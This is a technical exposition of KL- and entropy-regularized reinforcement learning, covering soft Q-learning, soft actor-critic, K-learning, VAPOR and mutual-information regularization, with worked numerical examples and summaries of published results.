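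Using the 2008 model in a random environment brings back the optimism. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a safe route takes two steps to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The model treats the good outcome as if the agent could choose it for a penalty of ln 2 = 0.69. If future rewards are discounted heavily enough, the model predicts the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

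Causal entropy can also be justified without optimality variables. Ziebart and colleagues prove that their model minimizes the worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. This guarantee covers predictors that match the required averages and use only information revealed so far. Here an observer does the inference by fitting a reward to someone else's behaviour, and the observed agent need not be doing inference.

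### An environment the agent does not know

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without knowing the dynamics or the rewards, and its actions determine what it learns about them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the optimality variables leave out this uncertainty. The framework uses an estimate of each action's expected reward but not the uncertainty in that estimate. The probability it assigns to an action being optimal is therefore generally not closely related to the probability a Bayesian would calculate from the data.

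The test problem is a repeated choice among N actions with fixed rewards. Action 1 has a reward of 1. Action 2 has a reward of either +2 or −2, with equal probability, and the reward is the same every time. The other actions have a reward of 0.999. An agent that will play more than a few rounds should try action 2 first, because one attempt reveals its reward. If the reward is −2, the agent gets 3 less in that round than it would have from action 1. The regret, which is the average shortfall against an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start, is therefore 1.5.

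Thompson sampling repeatedly draws a possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for it. It tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it learns which environment it is in, and its regret is 2. Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the repaired recursion, uses only the expected reward of action 2, which is 0. With ten actions and β = 5, it would choose action 2 less than once in a thousand rounds. Its regret grows in proportion to N even at the best setting, β → 0, and typically grows exponentially for positive β.

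O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning as a remedy. It replaces β times the expected reward with the logarithm of the average of exp(β × reward), where the average is over the agent's uncertainty. For action 2 this is ln(0.5e^(2β) + 0.5e^(−2β)). With ten actions, the chance of choosing action 2 in the first round is as follows.

| Rationality parameter β | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
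| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 89% |

K-learning also sets β by solving an optimization problem. In the version that O'Donoghue and colleagues report, β is about 10.2, the chance of choosing action 2 is 94%, and the regret is at most 2.2.

The same kind of formula made the gamble attractive, but the uncertainty here has a different source. Action 2 has a fixed reward that the agent does not know yet, so an optimistic choice reveals the reward and the optimism then disappears. The gamble's odds are already known, so losing it a hundred times would not change its score. Optimism therefore helps when the agent doesn't know a fixed reward but hurts when the outcome is random, and a framework that treats both kinds of uncertainty as one probability distribution cannot get both right.

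In problems with many steps, K-learning keeps the soft recursion and adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks as the agent tries an action in a given state more often. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested it on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. The agent reaches the reward only if it moves right every time, and each move to the right carries a small penalty. An agent that moves at random needs about 2^N episodes to find the reward on a grid with N rows, or about a million for 20 rows. K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well to large grids, with tables and with small neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not.

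The objection does not apply to control in an environment the agent already knows. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that algorithms from the framework can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty. They criticize the claim that the framework provides a good exploration strategy, which Levine lists among its attractions.

### Defining optimality before inferring it

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, argue that earlier work never properly defined what it means for a state and action to be optimal. They define it as the event that the optimal policy for the true environment visits that state and takes that action. The posterior probability of this event depends on the agent's beliefs about the environment, and the definition does not use exponentiated reward.

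The requirement that the optimal policy visits the state is essential. In the paper's example, an agent can move right along a chain of L states, with a small negative reward for each move, or leave the chain with zero reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. At each state, moving right is the best action with probability one half. An agent that chooses according to this probability moves right only half the time, so it needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end, as soft Q-learning does. But moving right a few times and then leaving is never optimal, so the optimal policy visits the second state only if the final reward is +1. An agent that conditions on the optimal policy visiting its current state therefore keeps moving right once it gets there, and needs two episodes on average to reach the end.

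Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable in most cases, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR, which solves a concave optimization problem. In the chain, VAPOR reaches the end in the first episode. Its objective adds an optimism bonus and an entropy term to the expected reward, with a separate temperature for every state and action:

τ = σ / √(−2 ln p),

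where σ measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward and p is the approximate probability that the optimal policy goes there. For a given p, halving the uncertainty halves the temperature. This gives the entropy term a different meaning from a fixed price of information. It pays for exploration, and it vanishes once there is nothing left to learn.

VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning on large DeepSea grids. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched the peak performance of a comparable agent with fixed entropy regularization in about two thirds as many frames. This version uses only the policy's entropy and sets each temperature equal to the estimated uncertainty, so the Atari result is weaker evidence for the full method than the grid results.

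Work on active inference, which builds information seeking into the objective, also treats the two problems separately. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) uses one correction to stop plans from relying on lucky outcomes and others to reward informative observations. In three grid worlds, the complete method did better than versions that left out either kind of correction.

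### What the probabilities are about

The optimality variables in Levine's model do not represent anything observed. Levine remarks that one can remove them and multiply each trajectory's probability by the exponentiated reward directly, so they are a matter of notation. Their probabilities also depend on an arbitrary constant added to the rewards. For example, the coin-tossing mouse makes an optimal move with probability 0.625, but subtracting one more unit from both rewards lowers this to 0.3125 and leaves the policy unchanged. O'Donoghue and colleagues accordingly describe such probabilities as dummy variables in a calculation.

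Experience can show that a belief about the environment is wrong. For example, an agent that believes action 2 has an even chance of giving a reward of +2 will learn the actual reward when it tries the action. But no experience could show that one of these probabilities, such as 0.625, was too high.

The equivalence justifies using the tools of inference to compute a policy, including message passing, sampling and variational approximation. It doesn't show how a trained system produces its actions. A system could implement the mouse's policy by computing 0.8 with Bayes' rule or by reading the number from a table. Likewise, describing language-model fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior, doesn't show how the fine-tuned model produces its outputs.

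Any policy is soft-optimal for some reward, so a policy's match to such a posterior is not evidence of a goal either. An observer can learn something from the match only if something other than the policy determines or restricts the reward, such as the training process or a limit on which rewards the observer will consider.

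## What do soft Q-learning and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning optimize?

Treating control as inference, with the environment's dynamics held fixed, gives a recursion for the soft value. Soft Q-learning and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solve this recursion by trial and error, often with neural networks. Most of these methods add an entropy bonus instead of subtracting a KL penalty. The two objectives often give the same policy, but they can differ when the number of actions or the length of an episode varies.

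### The soft Bellman backup

Take any reference policy π0, a price of information λ and a discount factor γ. Let Q(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the best attainable penalized reward afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s').

Choosing an action in s is then the single-decision problem again, with Q in place of r, so the soft value and the soft-optimal policy are

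V(s) = λ ln Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

π†(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

A soft Bellman backup computes V from the current estimates of Q and feeds it into the first equation to get new estimates.

Suppose a state has two actions with values 1 and 0, λ is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. The soft-optimal policy takes the better action with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.111 nats. The soft value is ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620, which is the expected value of 0.731 minus the penalty of 0.111. An ordinary Bellman backup would pass the maximum, 1, back to earlier states, and one that evaluated the reference policy would pass 0.5.

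Discounting, which made Todorov's equation nonlinear, here guarantees that repeated backups converge to a single solution. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, their soft values also differ by at most d, so after one discounted backup the estimates differ by at most γd.

### G-learning

Q-learning estimates action values from experience by moving each estimate toward the observed reward plus the discounted maximum estimate for the next state. Early in learning these estimates are noisy, and the maximum tends to pick an action whose value is overestimated. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most.

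Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate averages 0.5, so using it overestimates the value. With λ = 1 and a uniform reference, the soft value averages 0.217, and this bias approaches 0 as λ grows. But when the actions differ in value, a very high λ makes the estimate of the next state's value too low, because it is computed as if the agent would keep following the reference policy.

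G-learning replaces the maximum with the soft value and raises β = 1/λ as evidence accumulates. Fox and colleagues argue that if the current estimates are unbiased, some β keeps the update unbiased. The update is too pessimistic at β = 0 and too optimistic at infinite β, and it changes continuously in between. Their argument doesn't provide a way to find this β. In their experiments, they increased β in proportion to the number of steps and chose the rate from short trial runs.

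Fox and colleagues call the log ratio ln(π/π0) an "information cost". Their reference policy π0 can encode prior knowledge, such as a low probability of walking into a wall. Penalizing the information cost discourages the agent from committing to an action on weak evidence. The penalty's weight falls toward zero during training, so the final policy can be deterministic, and its information cost may be high even though the penalty has almost vanished.

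### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, keep a positive λ in the objective and maximize reward plus λ times the policy's entropy at every step. Their algorithm, soft Q-learning, handles continuous actions such as motor torques, so the sum in the soft value becomes an integral:

V(s) = λ ln ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) da.

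One neural network approximates Q, and the algorithm estimates the integral from sampled actions. Sampling from the soft-optimal policy is also difficult, so a second network learns to turn random noise into actions with approximately the right distribution. This distribution can have several peaks, so the policy can keep several good ways of doing a task. Unlike Boltzmann exploration, which only randomizes the current action, the method also steers toward states where the policy will have high entropy later.

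Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses two networks. The critic estimates Q. The actor is the policy, and training moves it toward the soft-optimal distribution for the critic's current estimates. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) proves that an idealized version, which alternates between evaluating and improving the policy, converges to the optimum. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes the practical algorithm, which can learn from stored experience. Its actor is usually a Gaussian, which has a single peak.

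Later versions of SAC adjust λ automatically. The engineer sets a target entropy, and λ rises when the policy's entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions. For a one-dimensional action between −1 and 1, the target is −1 and the uniform distribution has entropy ln 2 = 0.693 nats, so a policy that settles at the target has an average KL divergence from uniform of 1.693 nats per step. This number is the same for every task with that action range because it depends only on the engineer's target. Differences between tasks show up in λ instead.

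The target also depends on the units of the action. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) gives the example of an action between −0.005 and 0.005. The highest possible entropy is then ln 0.01 = −4.6 nats, so no policy can reach a target of −1. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution doesn't have this problem, because changing the units changes both distributions in the same way.

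### When an entropy bonus equals a KL penalty

If a state has n actions, the KL divergence from the uniform policy is ln n minus the policy's entropy H(π). The entropy bonus is therefore

λ H(π) = λ ln n − λ KL(π‖uniform).

If every state has n actions and every episode has T steps, the two objectives differ by Tλ ln n, whatever the policy. In a discounted task that never ends, they differ by λ ln n/(1 − γ), which is also the same for every policy. In the two-action example, the entropy version has a soft value of 1.313 instead of 0.620, but the action probabilities are the same.

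*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) treats the entropy bonus as a special case of the KL penalty, with a uniform reference policy, and remarks that this reference is a less obvious choice when there are many possible actions. Conversely, *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) notes that KL regularization amounts to redefining the rewards. Adding λ ln π0(a|s) to the reward of each action turns an entropy bonus into a KL penalty against π0.

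An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform reference are not equivalent when some states offer more actions than others. For example, an agent might choose between a room with ten doors, each worth 1, and a room with one door worth 3. With λ = 1, an entropy bonus makes the first room worth 1 + ln 10 = 3.30, more than the second. A KL penalty leaves the first room worth 1, because choosing a door uniformly at random matches the reference and makes the penalty zero.

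| | Entropy bonus | KL penalty to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the ten-door room | 3.30 | 1 |
| Soft value of the one-door room | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of entering the ten-door room | 57.5% | 11.9% |
| Expected reward | 1.85 | 2.76 |

In this example, the entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty against a different reference that gives all eleven doors the same probability. That reference enters the ten-door room ten times out of eleven, so the agent favors going elsewhere only if it gets enough extra reward there.

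*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) studies agents that have no external reward. An agent that maximizes entropy seeks out states with many available actions, whereas an agent penalized for KL divergence from the uniform policy acts uniformly in every state, even when the number of available actions varies between states.

Both versions treat actions as distinct even when they have the same effect. In an example from *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), two of three actions lead to the same next state, so choosing actions uniformly leads there two thirds of the time. Todorov's penalty on next states does not depend on how the designer lists the actions, unless the passive dynamics come from that list.

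Variable episode length also breaks the equivalence, even with a fixed number of actions. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) uses a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at one end, and the episode finishes when it reaches the other end or after 50 steps. Each step before the goal has a reward of −0.05. With two actions and λ = 0.2, a random policy gets an entropy bonus of 0.2 ln 2 = 0.14 per step, so each step before the goal adds about 0.09. Without discounting, 50 such steps would add up to about 4.4, while finishing is worth 0. A KL penalty can't make waiting better than finishing here, because it never adds to the reward.

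### A fixed reference and a moving one

Some algorithms use the KL divergence to limit how much the policy changes in one update. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) gives trust region policy optimization and proximal policy optimization (PPO) as examples, and distinguishes them from the soft-optimality methods above.

The difference shows up when we repeat the two-action example with the previous policy as the reference. The first update again gives the better action a probability of 0.731. The next starts from 0.731 and multiplies the odds by e once more, and so on:

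| Update | Fixed uniform reference | Previous policy as reference | KL from previous policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.031 |
| Limit | 0.731 | 1 | 0 |

After k updates with a moving reference, the policy is the one that a reference fixed at the starting policy would give with a KL penalty coefficient of λ/k. As k grows, this coefficient goes to zero, and the policy ends up maximizing reward alone.

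The sum of the KL penalties along the way does not measure how far the policy has moved. In this example, the KL divergences between successive policies add up to 0.229 nats, while the final policy's divergence from the uniform starting policy is 0.693 nats. Raising λ to 10 leads to the same final policy in smaller steps, and the sum falls to about 0.025 nats. Because the reference moves with the policy, λ sets the size of the steps. If the reference were fixed, λ would set how much reward the policy must gain for each nat of divergence from it.

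### The gap identity

For a single decision, a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective is λ times its KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy. The same is true over many steps if we add up the divergences in the states that the policy visits. Write V_π(s) for the expected discounted reward minus the KL penalty when the agent follows π from state s. Then

V(s) − V_π(s) = λ E_π[ Σ_t γ^t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π†(·|s_t)) ].

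Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, credits the result to papers by Nachum and colleagues in 2017 and Mei and colleagues in 2020. The proof starts from the single-decision result, with Q in place of r:

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ KL(π‖π0) = V(s) − λ KL(π‖π†).

The left side is what the agent would achieve by following π for one step and the soft-optimal policy afterwards. If it keeps following π, it also loses the discounted gap at the next state. The gap D(s) = V(s) − V_π(s) therefore satisfies

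D(s) = λ KL(π(·|s)‖π†(·|s)) + γ E_π[D(s')].

We get the sum by substituting the same equation for D(s'), then for D at the next state, and so on. The remaining term shrinks to zero with γ^t if the rewards are bounded and the divergence from the reference is finite.

Suppose that the two actions now give rewards of 1 and 0 and always return the agent to the same state, with γ = 0.9. The soft value is 0.620/(1 − 0.9) = 6.20. An agent that always takes the better action gets 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 per step after the penalty, for a total of 3.07. Its policy's KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 nats per step, and the discounted sum, 3.13, equals the difference between 6.20 and 3.07.

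Policies with the same information cost can have different gaps. A policy that takes the better action 26.9% of the time has the same information cost as the soft-optimal policy, 0.111 nats per step, but its gap is 0.462 per step. The information cost compares a policy only with the reference, whereas computing the gap requires knowing the reward and λ.

### What regularization saves in data

The gap identity explains why learning the soft-optimal policy can take less data than learning the reward-maximizing one. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error. If the agent in the single-decision example misjudges the difference between the action values by 0.1, it loses about 0.001, and if it misjudges the difference by 0.01, it loses about 0.00001. Estimation errors typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so the loss shrinks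 in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

Liu works out the savings for a learner that knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and can request sample transitions from any state and action. With K state–action pairs and an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), getting within ε of the soft value takes about

K H³ / (ε max(ε, λ))

samples, up to logarithmic factors and provided ε is not too large. No algorithm can do substantially better in this range. Without regularization the corresponding number is K H³/ε². With λ = 0.1, regularization saves a factor of ten at ε = 0.01 and a factor of 100 at ε = 0.001. The best earlier guarantees of this kind grew with H⁵.

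The reduction in required samples disappears if the aim is to maximize reward without a penalty. With a uniform reference, the optimal penalized and unpenalized values can differ by up to λH ln n, where n is the number of actions. For λ = 0.1, H = 10 and n = 10, that is 2.3 out of a maximum possible return of 10. Reducing this difference to ε requires λ to be about ε/(H ln n), which is typically smaller than ε, so the sample requirement returns to K H³/ε². If λ is large enough, the reference policy is nearly optimal for the penalized objective before the learner has seen any data, because its value is at most H³/(8λ) below the optimum.

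Liu also finds a statistical reason for holding the dynamics fixed. If conditioning on optimality can change the dynamics, learning the resulting solution can take a number of samples exponential in H/λ.

Other 2026 results extend the faster rate to learners with less control over their data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Its simplest algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, but the bound includes a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/λ), where H is now the episode length. For ten steps and λ = 1, that is e^110. Lowering the value estimates for poorly covered actions removes this factor and leaves a dependence on H⁷. The recorded data must still cover every action the reference might take in the states that the soft-optimal policy visits, because that policy never rules any of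 them out.

In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar rate for imitation learning, where the learner must also infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. They combine the KL penalty with a quadratic penalty on the learned reward. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for a learner whose model cannot represent the true values exactly, so their bound has an extra term that grows with the mismatch. Like Liu, they judge the learner against the soft-optimal policy.

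### What is the entropy term for?

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, find the usual reasons for adding entropy unsatisfying. One reason is exploration, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and many researchers train a random policy and then evaluate its deterministic version. Another is that the entropy bonus may make optimization smoother, but that doesn't explain why solving a different problem should give a good answer to the original one. They identify two problems for which the entropy-regularized policy is the right answer, both involving uncertainty about the reward.

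In the first problem, an agent keeps trying options until it finds a hidden target. If it chooses option i with probability π(i) on every attempt, it needs 1/π(i) attempts on average when i is the target. If the agent believes that i is the target with probability p(i), the policy with the lowest expected number of attempts chooses each option in proportion to the square root of p(i). Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with λ = 1 gives the same policy if the reward is ½ ln p(i).

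For example, suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. The best fixed policy looks left two thirds of the time and finds the cookie in 0.8/(2/3) + 0.2/(1/3) = 1.8 attempts on average. Looking left 80% of the time takes 2 attempts, and always looking left never succeeds if the cookie is in the right jar. But an agent that remembers where it has looked can try the left jar and then the right, which takes only 1.2 attempts on average. The result therefore explains randomness in an agent that cannot change its policy between attempts. For tasks with many steps, Eysenbach and Levine also have to assume that some policy can produce the required distribution over trajectories.

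The second problem is a game in which an adversary changes the reward after seeing the policy π. For any distribution q over actions, the average of −ln q under π is at least the entropy of π, with equality when q = π. Expected reward plus entropy is therefore the lowest expected reward π can get when the adversary may choose any reward of the form r − ln q. In the KL version, the adversary chooses among rewards of the form r − λ ln(q/π0). If the two action values are 1 and 0, λ is 1 and the reference π0 is uniform, the adversary's best reply to the soft-optimal policy makes both actions worth 0.620. An agent that always takes the first action gets 1 − ln 2 = 0.307 in the worst case.

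This guarantee applies only to rewards in that family, where the adversary can make one action worse only by making another better. Eysenbach and Levine confirmed both results on randomly generated problems with five actions, using rewards and adversaries that matched their theorems. These experiments don't show that uncertainty in practical tasks takes the form the theorems assume.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how the same preference for randomness can lead to poor decisions. In its example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. The agent then picks again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. To maximize reward, the agent should go to the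 good state and then pick a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, however, the first choice has a soft value of −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one. The exact soft-optimal policy goes to the bad state about 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its policy had a single peak, which settled in the half of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO learned to go to the good state.

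Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy would not fix this example. Hitting the safe tenth of the range requires a divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. At λ = 1, the penalty reduces the good state's reward of 1 to −1.30, which is worse than the −1 available in the bad state, where no precision is needed. The optimal policy for this objective therefore chooses the bad state at λ = 1, and chooses the good state only when λ is below about 0.87.

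Zhang and colleagues generalize the example to any decision process with continuous actions. They insert a state between a chosen state and each of its successors. There, some actions lead to the original successor and the rest to a new, final state. By adjusting the sizes of these two sets of actions and the final reward, they can give the inserted state any soft value. This lets them make the maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state follow any distribution over actions, while the reward-maximizing policy stays the same. Repeating the construction in every state can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem shows that such problems exist for any positive λ, but not how common they are.

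In their experiments, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by controlling its four rotors separately, and controlling a four-legged robot. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well with simplified dynamics but failed with realistic ones. In one critical vehicle state, the value estimates that included entropy were higher for steering further off the path, while estimates trained on the same data without entropy were higher for braking and steering back. Automatic tuning of λ helped in some of these tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO.

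PPO and SAC differ in many ways besides the entropy term, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy is the cause. Zhang and colleagues also modified SAC to use the estimates without entropy whenever the two sets of estimates differed substantially. This improved control of both the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is more direct evidence that entropy was hurting the original algorithm's performance. They don't propose the change as a practical method, because comparing the estimates across all actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

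The entropy term helped in other tasks. SAC outperformed PPO at balancing a two-link arm, making a one-legged robot hop and reaching a goal behind a wall. In the last task, PPO narrowed its policy around moves that brought it closer to the goal but left it stuck in front of the wall, while SAC kept trying other moves and found a way around. Randomness helped SAC discover the route, but the final policy doesn't need to stay random to follow it. Lowering λ during training, as G-learning does, could keep some of this early benefit and penalize precise actions less later.

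## What does the penalty measure when the reference policy is learned?

The methods so far compare the policy with a reference chosen in advance, usually the uniform policy, or with an earlier copy of the policy. A uniform reference penalizes every precise action, even one that is right in every situation. Learning the reference from the policy's behaviour removes this penalty for precision itself. The penalty then measures only how much actions depend on information the reference does not receive, so its meaning depends on which information the designer withholds.

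### A reference that cannot see the state

Let p(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, and let the reference ρ(a) give the same action probabilities in every state. Write π̄(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s) for the policy's state-blind average, which is how often it takes each action overall. Then

Σ_s p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖ρ) = I(S;A) + KL(π̄‖ρ).

We can prove this by splitting the log ratio ln(π/ρ) into ln(π/π̄) + ln(π̄/ρ) and averaging over states and actions. The first term averages to the mutual information I(S;A) by definition. The second term doesn't involve the state, so its average depends only on the overall action frequencies and equals KL(π̄‖ρ), which is never negative and is zero only when ρ = π̄. The average KL divergence is therefore smallest when the reference is π̄, the policy averaged over states, and that minimum is I(S;A).

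The example of the mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 shows how much the choice matters. The rows below differ only in how the cheese is placed, and the mouse's expected reward is 0.6 in all of them.

| Cheese on the left | Mouse goes left overall | Average KL to a coin toss | I(S;A) | KL from π̄ to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
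| 75% of the time | 0.65 | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.046 |
| Always | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |

In the last row the state never varies, so the mouse's movements carry no information about it. The mutual information is therefore zero, even though this mouse gets to the cheese as reliably as the first one. If the penalty were on I(S;A), the mouse would have no reason to stop at 0.8, because always going left would earn a reward of 1 without any penalty.

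### Choosing the policy and the reference together

If we maximize expected reward minus λ times the average KL divergence over both the policy and the reference, the objective becomes expected reward minus λ I(S;A). There is no general closed form for the best pair, but each half is easy given the other. Starting from any reference, one alternates between two steps:

π(a|s) = ρ(a) exp(r(s,a)/λ) / Z(s),

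ρ(a) = Σ_s p(s) π(a|s).

The first step computes the soft-optimal policy for the current reference, and the second replaces the reference with that policy's average over states. Neither step can lower the objective.

Suppose the cheese is on the left 75% of the time and λ is again 1.44. The reference's probability of going left starts at 0.5, rises to 0.65, then 0.740, then 0.794, and converges to 0.917. The final mouse goes left 97.8% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 73.3% of the time when it is on the right. It still reaches the cheese 80% of the time overall, but its mutual information is 0.062 nats, compared with 0.147 for the mouse that treats both sides alike. It uses less information because it makes most of its mistakes when the cheese is on the right, which is the rarer case. If the cheese is on the left more than 80% of the time, the best policy at this λ is to go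 left every time.

Information theorists call this procedure the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and use it in rate–distortion theory, the mathematical study of lossy compression. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, point out that for a single decision the two problems are mathematically equivalent, with the action as a compressed description of the state. The standard formula for a biased binary signal gives the mouse's result directly, as the entropy of the cheese's position (0.562 nats) minus the entropy of a 20% error rate (0.500 nats), which is 0.062 nats.

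Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, prove that the average shortfall over the first M rounds is at most λ ln(n)/M if the procedure starts from a uniform policy over n actions. The starting policy must give every action nonzero probability, because the first step multiplies probabilities, so an action at zero stays at zero.

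Learning the reference also changes how a heavy information penalty affects the policy. Raising λ pushes the policy toward random behaviour if the reference is fixed and uniform, but toward the best behaviour that ignores the state if the reference is learned. When the cheese is on the left 75% of the time, the best the mouse can do without using the state is always go left, for an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0 for choosing at random.

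### When the policy decides which states it visits

In a task with many steps, the state distribution p(s) depends on where the policy takes the agent, so the best reference does too. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the best reference that ignores the state is still the policy averaged over states, with each state weighted by its discounted frequency of visits.

As a result, the penalty for an action in one state depends on what the agent does in other states. Suppose an agent always moves right nine times and then up once. Its state-blind average is 90% right and 10% up, so without discounting the penalty is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats for each move right and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats for the move up, for a total of 3.25. If a shortcut lets the agent skip eight of the moves right, the average becomes half right and half up. The penalty for the same upward move from the same state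 then falls to 0.693 nats, and the total falls to 1.39.

A learned reference ties all the states together, but the soft Bellman backup updates each state separately. Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain that the standard proofs of a unique solution and of convergence therefore don't carry over directly. They restore part of the theory by fixing the state distribution p(s) in advance, independently of the policy. The alternating procedure then solves each backup. They don't prove that repeated backups converge, although the values did converge in a grid world.

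### Learning the reference during training

The tabular version of MIRL, Grau-Moya and colleagues' algorithm, modifies Q-learning. At each step it moves the reference slightly toward the current policy's action probabilities and computes soft values with that reference. The agent explores by drawing actions from the reference, so it tries generally useful actions more often.

Grau-Moya and colleagues first compared MIRL with ordinary Q-learning and with soft Q-learning, which uses a uniform reference, on two small grids. In a corridor of 3 by 20 cells with the goal at the right end, MIRL clearly did better than both. On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent had to go left exactly once, all three did about equally well. A reference that reflects average behaviour helps most when one action is nearly always right.

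They then trained a neural-network version on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random player and 100 is a human. MIRL's median score at the end was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than that of a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no regularization. It reached soft Q-learning's final level in about half as many steps. Taking each method's best saved version on each game gives a smaller difference:

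| | DQN | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean normalized score | 356% | 389% | 413% |
| Games with the highest score | 3 | 5 | 11 |

MIRL changes both exploration and value estimates, so Grau-Moya and colleagues ran soft Q-learning on eight of the games with MIRL's style of exploration. Soft Q-learning's scores improved slightly but stayed below MIRL's, which suggests that most of MIRL's advantage came from its value estimates. They also note that MIRL could fail when an action is essential once but harmful everywhere else, because the reference may give that action so little probability that the agent never discovers its use.

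Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the approach to continuous actions with an algorithm called MIRACLE, in which a separate network learns the state-blind reference from stored actions. They tested it on simulated robots with ten random seeds per experiment. Their version of SAC differed from MIRACLE only in its reference, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning the reference. MIRACLE consistently outperformed SAC on the simpler robots. On the more complex robots, it outperformed two other standard methods but did not always improve on SAC, though it clearly did on a four-legged robot called Ant. They attribute the mixed results to the penalty pulling the policy toward past actions, which may differ from the actions the optimization favours.

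In MIRL, as in G-learning, λ falls during training until the penalty almost disappears, so MIRL's scores aren't evidence that the final policies use little information about the state.

### Limiting the final policy

In *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) want the finished policy to be simple. Their capacity-limited actor-critic (CLAC) modifies SAC to penalize mutual information, with λ fixed throughout training. They argue that a policy with low mutual information avoids using different actions in similar states for a tiny gain, and so should perform better when conditions change.

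The first test by Malloy and colleagues is a chain of five states. In each state the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving on depends on how close that number is to a hidden value. They drew the hidden values from a distribution with a mean of about 0.29, and drew new ones every 50,000 steps for a million steps. After the last change, CLAC at first did worse, but it recovered quickly and overtook both SAC and a version of CLAC whose penalty faded as MIRL's does. By then it had learned roughly where good actions lie across different hidden values. Malloy and colleagues designed this task to bring out the difference between the methods, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

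The second test used a simulated double pendulum and the Ant robot. After training, the experimenters changed friction, mass, applied force and gravity by up to 5%, and then by 5% to 10%. CLAC still performed well, while the other two methods lost much of their performance. The difference was clearer for Ant. There were few training runs, with eight agents per method for Ant. Malloy and colleagues also had no implementation of the original MIRL, so they used their own variant for the fading-penalty comparison.

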